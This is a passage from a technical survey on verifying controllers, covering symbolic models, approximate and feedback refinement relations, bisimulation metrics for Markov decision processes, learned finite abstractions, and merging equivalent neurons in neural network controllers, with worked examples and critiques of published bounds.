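The result is a *symbolic model*, a finite transition system whose states stand for small regions of the real state space. If an incremental Lyapunov function exists and the grid is fine enough, the model is approximately bisimilar to the plant with precision ε. In the simplest case, where V is never smaller than the ordinary distance, the grid needs η ≤ (1 − ρ)ε/c, which is the bound from the recursion solved for η. A plant that contracts slowly has ρ close to 1, so it needs a very fine grid.

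Their first example is a circuit that raises a voltage by opening and closing a switch. It has two state variables, the current through a coil and the (rescaled) voltage across a capacitor, and the aim is to keep them inside a 0.4 by 0.1 box. The Lyapunov function shrinks by only about 0.7 per cent per sampling period, so η has to be 145 times smaller than ε. With grid points 0.025 apart, only 85 points lie in the box, but the precision is 2.6, many times the size of the box. A grid 100 times finer gives a model with 642,001 states and a precision of 0.026. Building the model and computing a controller took less than a minute. The controller keeps the model inside the box, but the real circuit only inside a larger box, 0.452 by 0.152.

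The system in the second example has two modes. Each is stable on its own, but the system becomes unstable if the controller alternates between them every time unit. Girard and colleagues restored incremental stability by making the controller stay in each mode for at least two time units. The model then has to record the current mode and the time since the last switch, which multiplies its size by eight, to 7,696,008 states. The controller keeps the model out of an unsafe box of 3 by 2. At a precision of 0.34, this guarantees only that the real system stays out of a 2.32 by 1.32 box inside it, which has about half the area.

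Both plants have two state variables. The car-following loop has six, so a grid with 100 cells per variable would have 100⁶ = 10¹² cells. With 1,601 points per variable, as the circuit needed along its longer side, the grid would have about 10¹⁹. Storing one byte per cell of the coarser grid would take a terabyte, not including transitions.

*Symbolic Models for Stochastic Switched Systems* (2014) describes a way to avoid the grid for incrementally stable systems, including those with random disturbances. In these systems, the effect of the initial state fades over time, so the most recent modes largely determine the current state. A model can therefore use the sequence of the last N modes as its state. With two modes and N = 20, there are about a million sequences, however many state variables the plant has. But if the effect of the initial state fades slowly, N must be large, and with two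 modes each extra step doubles the number of sequences. The method also relies on a small number of modes, whereas a network that can output any acceleration in a continuous range has infinitely many actions.

### When the controller chooses the actions

Engineers also use finite models to compute controllers. They solve the control problem on the model, where an algorithm can search all the options, and then transfer the solution to the plant. Ordinary bisimulation isn't suited to this because it doesn't distinguish the controller's choice of action from the effect of disturbances, which determine which of the possible next states follows.

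An *alternating simulation* separates the two. Suppose a real state s is related to a model state t. For every action available at t, there must be an action at s such that every state the plant might then reach is related to some successor of t. A plan made on the model therefore covers whatever happens in the plant. The approximate version also requires the observations of related states to differ by at most ε, and an approximate alternating *bisimulation* requires matching in both directions.

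According to *Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (2016), a computer can build a finite model with this property for any plant with incremental input-to-state stability. This version of incremental stability allows two trajectories to have different inputs, and requires that the distance between them eventually depend only on how much those inputs differ. A program can then translate a controller for the model into one for the plant.

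The translated controller has two practical drawbacks, which Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015) describe in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*. First, it may need the exact state as input. Suppose a model merges "left of the lane centre" and "right of the lane centre" into one state, "off centre", with an action "correct" that leads to "centred". Each real state has an action that matches "correct", so the alternating simulation holds. But a car on the left has to steer right and a car on the right has to steer left, and a controller that receives only "off centre" can't determine which way to steer. Reissig and colleagues give a three-state system with this structure and prove that no controller that reads only the merged state can reproduce the plan.

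The second drawback is memory use. The translated controller may have to run the whole model alongside the plant to keep track of the current model state, and such a model can have millions of states and billions of transitions.

Reissig and colleagues remove both drawbacks with a stricter relation, the *feedback refinement relation*. If a real state s is related to a model state t, it requires two things:

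- Every action available at t is also available at s.
- If the plant moves from s to s′ under such an action, then every model state related to s′ is a successor of t under the same action.

The lane example fails this test because the same steering command doesn't correct both cars. When the test succeeds, the controller only has to find the cell that contains the measurement and apply the action the solution prescribes for that cell. Reissig and colleagues proved that this arrangement works with every controller designed on the model if and only if the relation holds. Cells may overlap, so the method can allow for measurement errors. If noise makes it unclear which of two cells the state is in, the model covers both.

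*Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) classes the relation as a special case of alternating simulation. The relation doesn't require incremental stability, or even a distance between states. If the plant spreads states apart, the model has more successors per cell. The model is an over-approximation, so a controller may exist for the plant even if the search finds none for the model. An approximate bisimulation works in both directions, so a failure on the model does give information about the plant, up to the margin.

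To build the model, the program simulates the plant from the centre of each cell and computes how far any other state in the cell can end up from that trajectory. It then adds a transition from the cell to every cell that the resulting box touches. For example, the state of a car in a maze has two position variables and a heading, and each cell extends 0.1 to either side of its centre in position and about 5 degrees in heading. The uncertainty doesn't grow if the car stands still, but if it drives straight at speed 0.9 for one sampling period of 0.3, the uncertainty in heading increases the uncertainty in position from 0.1 to about 0.124.

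This model had 37 million transitions. Building it took 2.25 seconds, and finding a controller that patrols forever between two areas without hitting a wall took another 0.54 seconds. When Reissig and colleagues replaced the separate growth bounds with a single worst-case bound for all speeds and steering angles, the model had only 16 per cent more transitions, but no controller existed for it. For an airliner's landing, also with three state variables, they used 210 cells per variable, which produced about 9.4 billion transitions and took 11 minutes. This method too therefore becomes impractical after a few more variables.

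The theorem covers any controller that reads only the cell, including a neural network that receives each cell's representative as its input. Verification is then easier than designing a controller, because the program has to simulate only the action that the network takes in each cell. (Rounding inputs in this way changes the controller, which a later section examines.)

### Proofs for loops that contain neural networks

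If a network reads the exact state, the approximate bisimulation approach needs a proof that the closed loop is incrementally stable. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) gives such proofs for linear plants. The proofs use a property of common neurons such as the ReLU. If a neuron's summed input changes by a, its output changes by some b in the same direction and by no more than a, so b(a − b) is never negative. A solver combines these inequalities for all the neurons with the plant's equations and looks for a quadratic measure of distance that shrinks at every step, which amounts to checking one large matrix inequality.

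The matrix grows with the number of neurons, and the full method failed at 80 layers of 50 neurons each on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Wang and colleagues therefore first summarise the earlier layers with a bound similar to a Lipschitz constant, which leaves a matrix inequality whose size depends only on the plant and the last two layers. This reduced method worked for a plant with five state variables and a network of 5,000 layers.

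They also computed how strongly differences in disturbance affect the state, which is needed to turn a rounding error into an error bound. For a spacecraft docking problem with four state variables and a network controller with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the full method gave a factor of 1.15 and the reduced one 1.23. A simpler method that describes the whole network by a single Lipschitz constant gave 1.79.

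Wang and colleagues took the docking physics from the benchmark that no tool could prove in the annual competition, but they didn't solve that benchmark. They built a new controller, in which a network adds a correction to a conventional linear controller, and proved a bound on sensitivity rather than the benchmark's safety condition. Their inequality also must cover every pair of states, so it can't hold for a network that sends neighbouring states around opposite sides of an obstacle.

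A neural network can also be part of the proof. In *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems*, Basu, Dey and Jagtap (2025) train a small network to serve as the incremental Lyapunov function of a plant whose equations are unknown. They check the required inequalities at sampled states and inputs, with enough margin for a Lipschitz constant to guarantee that the inequalities also hold between samples. Because the conditions apply to pairs of states, a plant with two state variables requires a four-dimensional search. The examples have one and two state variables, and training took 10 to 15 minutes.

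The guarantee depends on the plant's Lipschitz constant, which Basu and colleagues estimate from data. In their larger example, an electric motor, their estimate of 0.048 is wrong. In the equations they give for the motor, each variable keeps 90 per cent of its value from one step to the next, so the constant must be at least 0.9. With 0.9, the correction for the gaps between samples is about 0.0107, which exceeds the margin of 0.01 that the training achieved. The factor of 0.9 shows that the motor is incrementally stable, but the learned function doesn't prove it.

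The recursion also needs a bound on η, the model's error in a single step. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) computes one for networks that imitate a plant. The program divides the state space into boxes. In each box, it replaces the plant with a linear approximation and a bound on the remainder, and a network verifier then looks for a state where the network could be off by more than the permitted error. If it finds one, the program tests that state on the true equations. If the error there is within the limit, the linear approximation was too crude, so the program splits the box and tries again.

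Mathiesen and colleagues report results for plants with up to seven variables. A verifier can then analyse the network instead of the plant and treat the error as a bounded disturbance at every step. The certificate doesn't limit how these disturbances build up over time, which still depends on L.

Nadali, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations*, learn the relation between two systems directly. They start from a simple source system with a working controller and a more complex target system, and train two networks. One determines whether a source state and a target state are related, and the other translates each source action into an action for the target. If the pair of networks passes the checks, every controller for the source also works on the target once translated, and the two systems' outputs stay within ε of each other.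 A safety proof for the source then also holds for the target if it has a margin of ε. The translated controller must simulate the source system while it runs, much like those that Reissig and colleagues wanted to avoid.

The checks cover a finite set of sampled state pairs, combined with sampled source actions. The networks must satisfy the conditions of an approximate simulation at each sample with some margin, and known Lipschitz constants extend the result to the states in between. In one example, a three-variable car model controls a five-variable one to within 0.02, after 20 minutes of training on 50 million samples. In the other, a two-variable single pendulum controls a four-variable double pendulum to within 0.05, after 12 hours of training.

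The sample counts are too small for the theorem to apply, because it requires the samples to be the centres of cubes that together cover all pairs of states with close outputs. In the car example, the cubes have sides of 0.002 and the source car's variables have ranges of 5, 8 and 2. Covering the source states alone takes 2,500 × 4,000 × 1,000 = 10¹⁰ cubes, 200 times the number of samples, and covering the pairs takes far more. In the simulated runs, the two cars stay close together, but this doesn't prove that they would from every state. Nadali and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of variables, and five variables are already too many under their covering condition.

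## Equivalence between states when outcomes are random

A gust of wind or a slipping tyre can send a vehicle to different next states from the same state and command. Merging states can also make a model random even when the plant is deterministic. Suppose a cart takes five control steps to cross one cell of its track. A model that records only the cell doesn't include how far across the cart is, so it can only give a probability of 4/5 for staying and 1/5 for leaving at each step. When outcomes are random, equivalence has to compare their probabilities.

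### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which the designers of ACAS Xu also used. For every state s and action a, it gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each state s′, and a reward r(s, a), a number that is higher for more desirable behaviour. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, so a controller is a policy. The *value* of a state is the expected sum of all future rewards, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. The best value that any policy can achieve from s satisfies

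V\*(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′)].

Under the stricter definition given earlier, two states are *bisimilar* if they have the same reward and the same probability of entering each class under every action. Their probabilities of moving to individual states may differ as long as the total for each class is the same. Partition refinement still finds the classes, but it now splits them by reward and by the probability of entering each of the other classes.

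Merging bisimilar states loses very little. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) gives general conditions under which properties carry over between the original system and the merged one. The framework covers safety conditions, values and distances between states, if each can be defined in terms of single steps.

The exact definition is sensitive to tiny differences in probability, however. Suppose a delivery robot on a ramp either reaches its dock or falls off, and then stays there. It earns a reward of 1 at every step while docked and 0 otherwise. The robot falls with probability 0.1 from state s and 0.101 from state t. The two states are not bisimilar, and they still wouldn't be if the probabilities differed by a billionth. Engineers usually estimate such probabilities from experiments, and two estimates almost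 never agree exactly.

### The bisimulation metric

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance d. Up to a scaling factor, it satisfies

d(s, t) = maxₐ [|r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ W(s, t, a)].

Here W is the *transport distance* between the distributions over next states from s and from t. We can turn the first distribution into the second by moving probability between states. Moving an amount m from u to v adds m · d(u, v) to a total, and W is the smallest total possible. Moving probability between states that behave alike therefore adds little.

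The distance d appears on both sides of the equation, so it is a *fixed point*. To compute it, a program starts with all distances at zero and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. The first round gives the differences in immediate reward, and each later round accounts for one more step. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 66 rounds are enough to reduce it a thousandfold. Two states end up at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

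For the robot with γ = 0.9, docked and fallen differ by 1 in reward at every step, so the distance d between them satisfies d = 1 + 0.9d, which gives d = 10. The outcomes of s can be turned into those of t by moving a probability of 0.001 from docked to fallen. This plan has the smallest total of probability times distance, 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. The distance between s and t is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.

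The metric is useful because it bounds differences in value: |V\*(s) − V\*(t)| ≤ d(s, t). The proof is by induction. Let Vₙ be the best value achievable over n steps and dₙ the distance after n rounds, both starting at zero. The inductive hypothesis is that |Vₙ(u) − Vₙ(v)| ≤ dₙ(u, v) for every pair of states u and v.

1. Two maxima over the same actions differ by at most the largest difference for any single action. So Vₙ₊₁(s) and Vₙ₊₁(t) differ by at most the difference in reward for some action a, plus γ times the difference between the average of Vₙ over the next states of s and its average over those of t.
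2. Turn one distribution into the other with the cheapest shipping plan. Moving m from u to v changes the average of Vₙ by at most m · |Vₙ(u) − Vₙ(v)|, which is no more than the shipping cost m · dₙ(u, v). The two averages therefore differ by at most the cost of the whole plan.
3. Adding the two parts gives at most dₙ₊₁(s, t), so the inequality also holds for n + 1. As n grows, Vₙ approaches V\* and dₙ approaches d.

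The robot's values are 8.1 in s and 8.091 in t. They differ by exactly 0.009, so the bound can't be improved in general.

An engineer can now merge every state within ε of a chosen seed state. Ferns and colleagues showed that the optimal value of a merged state then differs from that of each member by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 200ε for γ = 0.99. On a 25-cell grid world, the actual errors were smaller than the bounds, which became looser as γ increased. Computing all the distances takes time that grows faster than the fourth power of the number of states, so the method suits only small systems. The same three researchers extended the definition to continuous states in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012).

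ε can change during training. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* divides the error in value into a learning error, from not yet having solved the merged problem, and an abstraction error, from the merging itself. Its rule starts with large groups and splits them once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error. The rule has been tested only on small tasks whose states fit in a table.

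Because the metric takes the maximum over actions, it can overstate how much two states differ under a controller that is already fixed. A common variant compares only the average reward and the next states under one policy. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this variant merges states that need different actions. In each of two states, the policy chooses with equal probability between an action worth 0 and an action worth 1, but the action worth 1 is a different one in each state. The averages match, so the distance is zero. The states do have the same value under this policy, but a controller that reads only the merged state can't pick the right action in both, much like the car that receives only "off centre". Zhang and colleagues instead average the difference between rewards drawn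 independently in the two states, and report that this improves learning on simulated robot tasks. However, this gives a state with random rewards a positive distance even from itself.

### Late failures and small modelling errors

Discounting makes the metric finite, but it also gives little weight to late failures. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 1,000 steps ahead counts about 0.00004 times as much as an immediate one. Suppose system A never fails and system B fails with probability 0.001 at each step. The chance that B fails within k steps is 1 − 0.999ᵏ.

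| How the failure is counted | Difference between A and B |
|---|---|
| Within 50 steps | 0.05 |
| Within 1,000 steps | 0.63 |
| Within 5,000 steps | 0.99 |
| At any time | 1 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 0.09 |

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. Over that time, a mismatch of one in a thousand per step can mean that one system never fails while the other fails in more than half of runs.

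Suppose the transition probabilities of a model and the real system differ by at most δ at every step. The two can be run side by side from the same starting state with shared random numbers, so that whenever their states match, they make the same move with probability at least 1 − δ. They then stay together for k steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵏ, so the probabilities of any event within those steps differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ. To keep this bound below 0.01 for 1,000 steps, δ must be at most about 0.00001. While the total is small, the errors roughly add up, as they do in a deterministic loop with L = 1.

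One remedy is to drop the discount, but with γ = 1 the equation for d can have infinitely many solutions. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, therefore define the distance through a game played on a pair of states. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action for it. A matcher picks an action for the other state and a shipping plan that links the two distributions over next states. The challenger scores the difference in reward, and the game continues from a new pair drawn according to the plan. The distance is the challenger's total score under best play, which is uniquely defined but may be infinite.

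If the matcher can always bring the two states together within L rounds with probability at least q, the distance is at most RL/q, where R is the largest difference in reward. A docked robot and a fallen one never come together, and their rewards differ by 1 at every step, so their distance is infinite. An engineer can avoid this by replacing the running reward with a single penalty when the robot falls. The expected total penalty is then the probability of falling, and the distance between the two ramp states is 0.001.

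In some MDPs, the challenger can avoid a meeting forever by switching which of the two states it moves. Zurek and colleagues prevent this with a directed distance, in which the challenger must always move the same state. This distance is finite under much weaker conditions, but it bounds the difference in value in only one direction, so a two-sided bound requires computing the distance in both directions. The theory covers only finite sets of states and actions.

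Without a discount, distances can also jump when a probability changes only slightly. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which the controller is already fixed and each state carries a label, such as "safe" or "failed". The distance between two states is the smallest probability, over all ways of running them side by side, of ever reaching a pair with different labels. Systems A and B have the same structure as one of the paper's examples. The distance between them is 0 if B's failure probability is exactly zero and 1 if it is positive, however small, even though no finite experiment can distinguish those two cases.

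A discounted distance has no such jump, because it shrinks to zero along with B's failure probability, but it does this by giving almost no weight to late failures. Fatmi and colleagues instead keep the undiscounted distance and identify the pairs that are safe to merge. They call two states *robustly bisimilar* if one can run them side by side so that they reach the same state with probability 1. For example, if a coin is tossed until it lands on tails, a fair coin and a slightly biased one are both certain to land on tails eventually, so a bias of ε gives a distance of at most 2ε.

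The 2025 paper proved that the distance between robustly bisimilar states stays small under small changes in the model. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) proved that no other bisimilar states have this guarantee, and extended the test to states that are merely close. In one example, two pairs of states both have distance 0.05, but after an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities, one pair stays near 0.05 while the other jumps to 1. The test runs in polynomial time and takes little more computation than the distance, so it is worth running whenever the probabilities are estimates.

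### Learning a finite model

Most vehicles have continuous states and unknown transition probabilities, so a program can't compute these distances directly. It can instead learn a small *latent model*, together with a map φ from each real state to a state of the model. Gelada and colleagues introduced losses for training such models in their DeepMDP framework (2019). *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) adapted the framework to finite models. A program called a *model checker* can then compute the exact probability of an event in the resulting finite MDP.

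The quality of the model depends on two losses, both averaged over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs:

- The reward loss is the average difference between the real reward and the model's reward.
- The transition loss is the average transport distance between the real system's next states, translated by φ, and the next states in the model. If all distinct model states are a distance of 1 apart, this is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place.

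The cart that takes five steps to cross a cell has a large transition loss. The model puts 1/5 of the probability in the wrong place on the four steps where the cart stays in the cell, and 4/5 on the step where it leaves, so the average loss is 0.32. Smaller cells don't necessarily help, because a cell that takes two steps to cross gives a loss of 0.5.

The method starts from a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and proceeds as follows:

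1. Run the policy and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. Train a variational autoencoder on the recordings. This is a pair of networks, one that compresses each state into a short string of bits and one that reconstructs the state from it. The training also produces the model's transitions and rewards, and a *distilled* policy that reads only the bits.
3. Run the distilled policy in the real environment and estimate the two losses.
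4. Use a model checker to compute the probability of failure in the finite model.

If the transition loss is L, the discounted probability of an event such as a failure differs between the model and the real system by at most γL/(1 − γ), on average over the visited states. For L = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.099, just above the 0.09 in the table for system B. A system can therefore satisfy this bound and still have a 63 per cent chance of failing within 1,000 steps. The guarantee also applies only to the distilled policy, so the engineer has to deploy that policy instead of the original.

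The program estimates the loss by averaging over recorded steps. For each step, it subtracts from 1 the probability that the model assigned to the state that came next. The theorem requires 33,424 steps for the average to be within 0.01 of its true value with 99.5 per cent confidence. A bound on values to within 0.01 needs at least 1/(1 − γ)² times as many, which is over 300 million for γ = 0.99. The calculation relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which in its standard form assumes independent samples. Successive steps of one run are not independent, so the stated confidence is doubtful unless the samples come from separate runs or from steps far apart.

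Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard simulations: CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot, Pendulum and LunarLander. They considered models with 512 to 65,536 states. The distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals, and the reward loss stayed low, but the transition loss ended between 0.2 and 0.6 in most runs. With γ = 0.99, even a transition loss of 0.2 gives a bound of 19.8 on a difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The loss would have to be below about 0.01 for the bound to be informative at this discount.

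Delgrange and colleagues note that their estimate can exceed the true loss because it also counts randomness that the model predicts correctly. This happens only if the environment is random. In CartPole, for example, a state and an action determine the next state, so the estimate equals the true loss. The experiments show that a small finite model can support a good policy, but the measured losses are far too large to certify a low probability of failure over a long run.

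The training also minimises a different measure of mismatch, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a low training loss doesn't establish the guarantee by itself. A later Wasserstein version by the same three researchers (2023) trains on a transport distance, which brings the training objective closer to the quantity in the theorem.

Learned models can also *collapse*, meaning that the encoder maps almost every state to the same few model states. In CartPole, a model trained on uniformly sampled recordings ended up with two model states. Delgrange and colleagues prevented this by rewarding the encoder early in training for using many model states and replaying transitions from rarely used model states more often.

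The transition loss alone may not reveal a collapse. Suppose a robot fails once in 1,000 steps and the model has only two states, "safe" and "failed", with a probability of 0.001 of moving from "safe" to "failed". A robot about to tip over and a robot standing still are then the same state in the model, but the transition loss is only about 0.002, a hundredth of the best typical values in the experiments.

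### States that the policy rarely visits

The two-state model passes because the guarantee is an average. Rare states barely affect it, and states just before an accident are usually rare. Delgrange and colleagues also give a bound for individual pairs of merged states, but it is the average bound multiplied by 1/p + 1/q, where p and q are the fractions of time the policy spends in the two states. If the policy spends one step in 1,000 in each state, the bound is 2,000 times as large. A verifier that tracks reachable sets covers every state in the starting region, whereas the learned model's guarantee covers typical states and is only probably true.

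Averages become even less reliable when the policy changes. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes an agent that merges a common state with a rare one, which occurs with probability ε. The current policy almost always takes an action whose value is nearly the same in both, so merging them looks harmless. A second action earns 2 in the common state and −2/ε in the rare one. When exploring, the agent mostly receives the reward of 2, so it switches to the second action. The switch looks like an improvement, but with ε = 0.01 the action's average reward is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 200 = −0.02.

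Their remedy is to keep each new policy close to the old one. Each update can change an action's probability only by a factor between 2 − C and C, where C is a constant between 1 and 2. With C = 1.2, an action with a probability of 1 per cent can rise to at most 1.2 per cent, which leaves time to collect data on its consequences and to separate the two states. For finite state spaces, they prove that such updates never reduce the policy's value in any state and that the policy converges to the best one, provided it keeps trying every action and the training data cover every state. On 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or exceeded strong standard methods. The proof covers only the expected reward, so it does not guarantee that the agent never enters a dangerous state.

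The position paper *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes current estimates of abstraction error as conservative and often static, because they assume fixed data or a fully explored state space. In one example, a warehouse robot trained mainly in one corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe, but the training data contain no forklifts crossing there. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates as the robot collects data and treating the shortcut as uncertified until they are updated. The paper also points to work that combines verified local policies into longer plans. Each policy has its own error, and a route through ten regions can accumulate the errors of all ten policies.

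## Merging equivalent neurons and memory states

A verifier can also merge neurons inside the controller, replacing two that always give the same output with one. The controller still acts on a continuum of states, but each step of a reachability computation takes less time because there are fewer neurons to bound. If a controller has memory, merging equivalent memory states can reduce it to a diagram small enough for an engineer to read.

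### Equivalent neurons

Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, adapted bisimulation to neurons. The definition sorts the neurons of each layer into classes. Two neurons in the same class must have:

- the same activation function, such as the ReLU
- the same *bias*, which is the constant a neuron adds to its weighted inputs
- the same total incoming weight from each class in the previous layer

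The last of these totals is called a *pre-sum*. The definition resembles bisimulation for random systems, except that the totals are over incoming connections rather than outgoing transitions, because a neuron's inputs determine its value.

In Prabhakar's example, a network has two inputs and two hidden layers of three ReLUs each, and every bias is zero. The first two neurons of the first hidden layer form a class. In the second hidden layer, one neuron has weights 1 and 3 from this pair, and another has weights 2 and 2. Both pre-sums are 4, so when both neurons of the pair output v, each of these two second-layer neurons receives 4v from them. Their weights from the remaining first-layer neuron are also equal, so they always have the same output.

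The merged network has one neuron in place of each pair, joined by a connection of weight 4. The outgoing weights of merged neurons are also added together, so a later neuron that had weights of 5 and −2 from two merged neurons now has a weight of 3 from their replacement.

If each of the network's inputs is a class of its own, merging preserves the network's behaviour because neurons in the same class have the same value. This is true in the input layer, where each class has only one neuron. If it is true in one layer, each neuron in the next layer receives, from every class, that class's value times the neuron's pre-sum for that class. Neurons in the same class have equal pre-sums, biases and activation functions, so they have the same value too, and by induction this is true in every layer.

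### Finding the smallest merged network

Partition refinement works for neurons much as it does for states:

1. Put each input in its own class.
2. In every other layer, group the neurons by activation function and bias.
3. Look for a class whose members have different pre-sums from some class in the previous layer, and split it into groups with equal pre-sums.
4. Repeat until no class needs splitting.

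The result is the coarsest neuron bisimulation, so it gives the smallest network that this kind of merging can produce. (The algorithm as printed starts with all the inputs in one class. The guarantee then covers only inputs whose variables all have the same value, which is useless for a controller.)

For a network with n neurons and m connections, the running time is at most proportional to n̂(m + n log n), where n̂ is the number of neurons left at the end. An ACAS Xu network has 310 neurons, including inputs and outputs, and 13,000 connections, so this is at most about 5 million elementary steps. A computer can do that in well under a second, whereas verifying the network can take hours.

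The algorithm only compares weights, which makes it fast but also causes it to miss many redundant neurons. If two ReLUs have zero bias and one has twice the incoming weights of the other, its output is always twice as large. One neuron with adjusted outgoing weights could replace both, but the algorithm keeps them separate because their pre-sums differ. Trained weights also have many decimal places, so two sums of them are seldom exactly equal. Prabhakar therefore expects exact merging to shrink many networks very little.

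### Merging neurons within a tolerance

In the approximate version, the biases and pre-sums within a class can differ by up to δ. The merged neuron takes its bias and pre-sums from members of the class, so the resulting network depends on which members are chosen.

Prabhakar illustrates this with one input, three hidden neurons and one output. The first two hidden neurons have incoming weights of 0.8 and 1.0, and the third has a weight between 1.0 and 1.2. With δ = 0.2, we can merge the first two or the last two, but not all three, because the first and third differ by more than 0.2. Either merger leaves two hidden neurons, so there is no single coarsest merger, just as with approximately equivalent states.

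Merging now also changes the network's output. Let εᵢ be the largest possible difference in layer i between a merged neuron's value and the value of any neuron it replaced. The error has two sources:

- The previous layer's error passes through the weights, which can multiply it by up to a, the number of neurons per layer times the largest weight. (This assumes an activation function with Lipschitz constant 1, such as the ReLU.)
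- The changed weights and biases add up to b = (cM + 1)δ, where c is the number of classes per layer and M is the largest value of any neuron.

Prabhakar's proof doubles the first part, which gives εᵢ = 2a εᵢ₋₁ + b. This has the same form as the recursion for errors in a closed loop, with layers in place of time steps. After k layers, the bound is

((2a)ᵏ − 1) · b/(2a − 1).

(The theorem as printed has (2/a)ᵏ instead of (2a)ᵏ, which is a misprint.)

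For a network with six layers of 50 neurons and a largest weight of 0.1, a is 5 and the bound is (10⁶ − 1)/9 ≈ 111,000 times b. If no neuron's value exceeds 1 and there are close to 50 classes per layer, b is about 51δ. The bound then guarantees an output error below 0.1 only if δ is less than about 0.00000002, which is hardly different from requiring equality.

The doubling appears to be unnecessary. It allows for neurons in the same class having different values, but the one-layer argument uses only the difference between the merged and original values. Without the doubling, the factor for small δ falls from about 111,000 to about 3,900, which is still too large to be useful, mainly because the bound treats every weight as if it were the largest and assumes that all the errors add up. In a real network, many weights are smaller and errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

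Prabhakar left experiments to later work. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (2023) describes an implementation that clusters neurons whose incoming weights and biases differ by at most δ and picks a random member to represent each cluster. Comparing weights one by one is stricter than comparing pre-sums, so the program can match a neuron with incoming weights 1 and 3 to one with weights 2 and 2 only if it has already merged the previous layer.

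In *Bisimulation-based reduction of neural network controllers*, Gupta and Prabhakar (2025) study networks that act as controllers, where the effect of merging neurons depends on the closed loop. An exact merger leaves the loop unchanged because the controller is still the same function, but an approximate one adds an error to the command at every control step. In the car-following example, a constant error of 0.1 metres per second squared in the commanded acceleration would shift the follower's position by about a metre within five seconds if the feedback didn't correct it. The next section discusses comparing the behaviour of two whole networks on the same plant, as Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar do in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*.

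### Merging neurons for one set of inputs

A verifier usually needs a merged network to be accurate only on the inputs it is currently examining. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, therefore build a new merged network for each set of inputs during verification. Their method is part of CORA, one of the closed-loop tools in the annual competition.

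Before processing a layer, the program computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron's output over the given inputs. It groups neurons whose whole range lies within δ of a common value, removes them, and adds their possible contributions to the next layer's biases. For example, suppose one neuron outputs between 0.98 and 1 and has an outgoing weight of 2, and another outputs between 0.97 and 0.99 and has a weight of −1. The program removes both and adds their combined contribution, the interval from 0.97 to 1.03, to the bias of the neuron they feed.

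The merged network over-approximates the original on those inputs, so a safety proof for the merged network also holds for the original. The error depends on the neurons' actual ranges instead of a worst case over all inputs.

Ladner and Althoff's method and neuron bisimulation merge different sets of neurons. Two neurons with matching weights are bisimilar, but the method keeps both if their outputs vary widely over the input set. It can also remove neurons with completely different weights if each is nearly constant on that set. A common case is a ReLU that outputs zero throughout the set, which the method can remove without introducing any error.

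The program chooses δ automatically. It first uses a binary search to find a δ that keeps only a very small share of the neurons. If the proof fails, it keeps more neurons and tries again, ending with the original network if necessary.

Ladner and Althoff also ran tests with fixed values of δ to measure its effect. One test used a handwritten-digit classifier with six layers of 200 sigmoid neurons, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. The task was to prove that the classification stays the same when every pixel may change by up to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

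| Tolerance δ | Neurons left | Images still proved, relative to the full network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99% |
| 0.005 | 42% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 64% | 100% |

For a ReLU network of the same size, about 55 per cent of the neurons remained at every tolerance, because most of the removed neurons always output zero. In other digit classifiers, with two to six layers of 256 neurons, 5 to 15 per cent remained and every proof still succeeded.

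The savings on controllers are smaller. For one property of ACAS Xu, merging left 61 per cent of the neurons, and the average verification time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. The ACAS Xu networks are small and their properties cover wide ranges of distances and angles, so fewer neurons stay nearly constant. The program built the merged network once for the whole input region. When it split the region, it reused that network on every piece, which is valid because the limits on each neuron also hold on any subset of the region.

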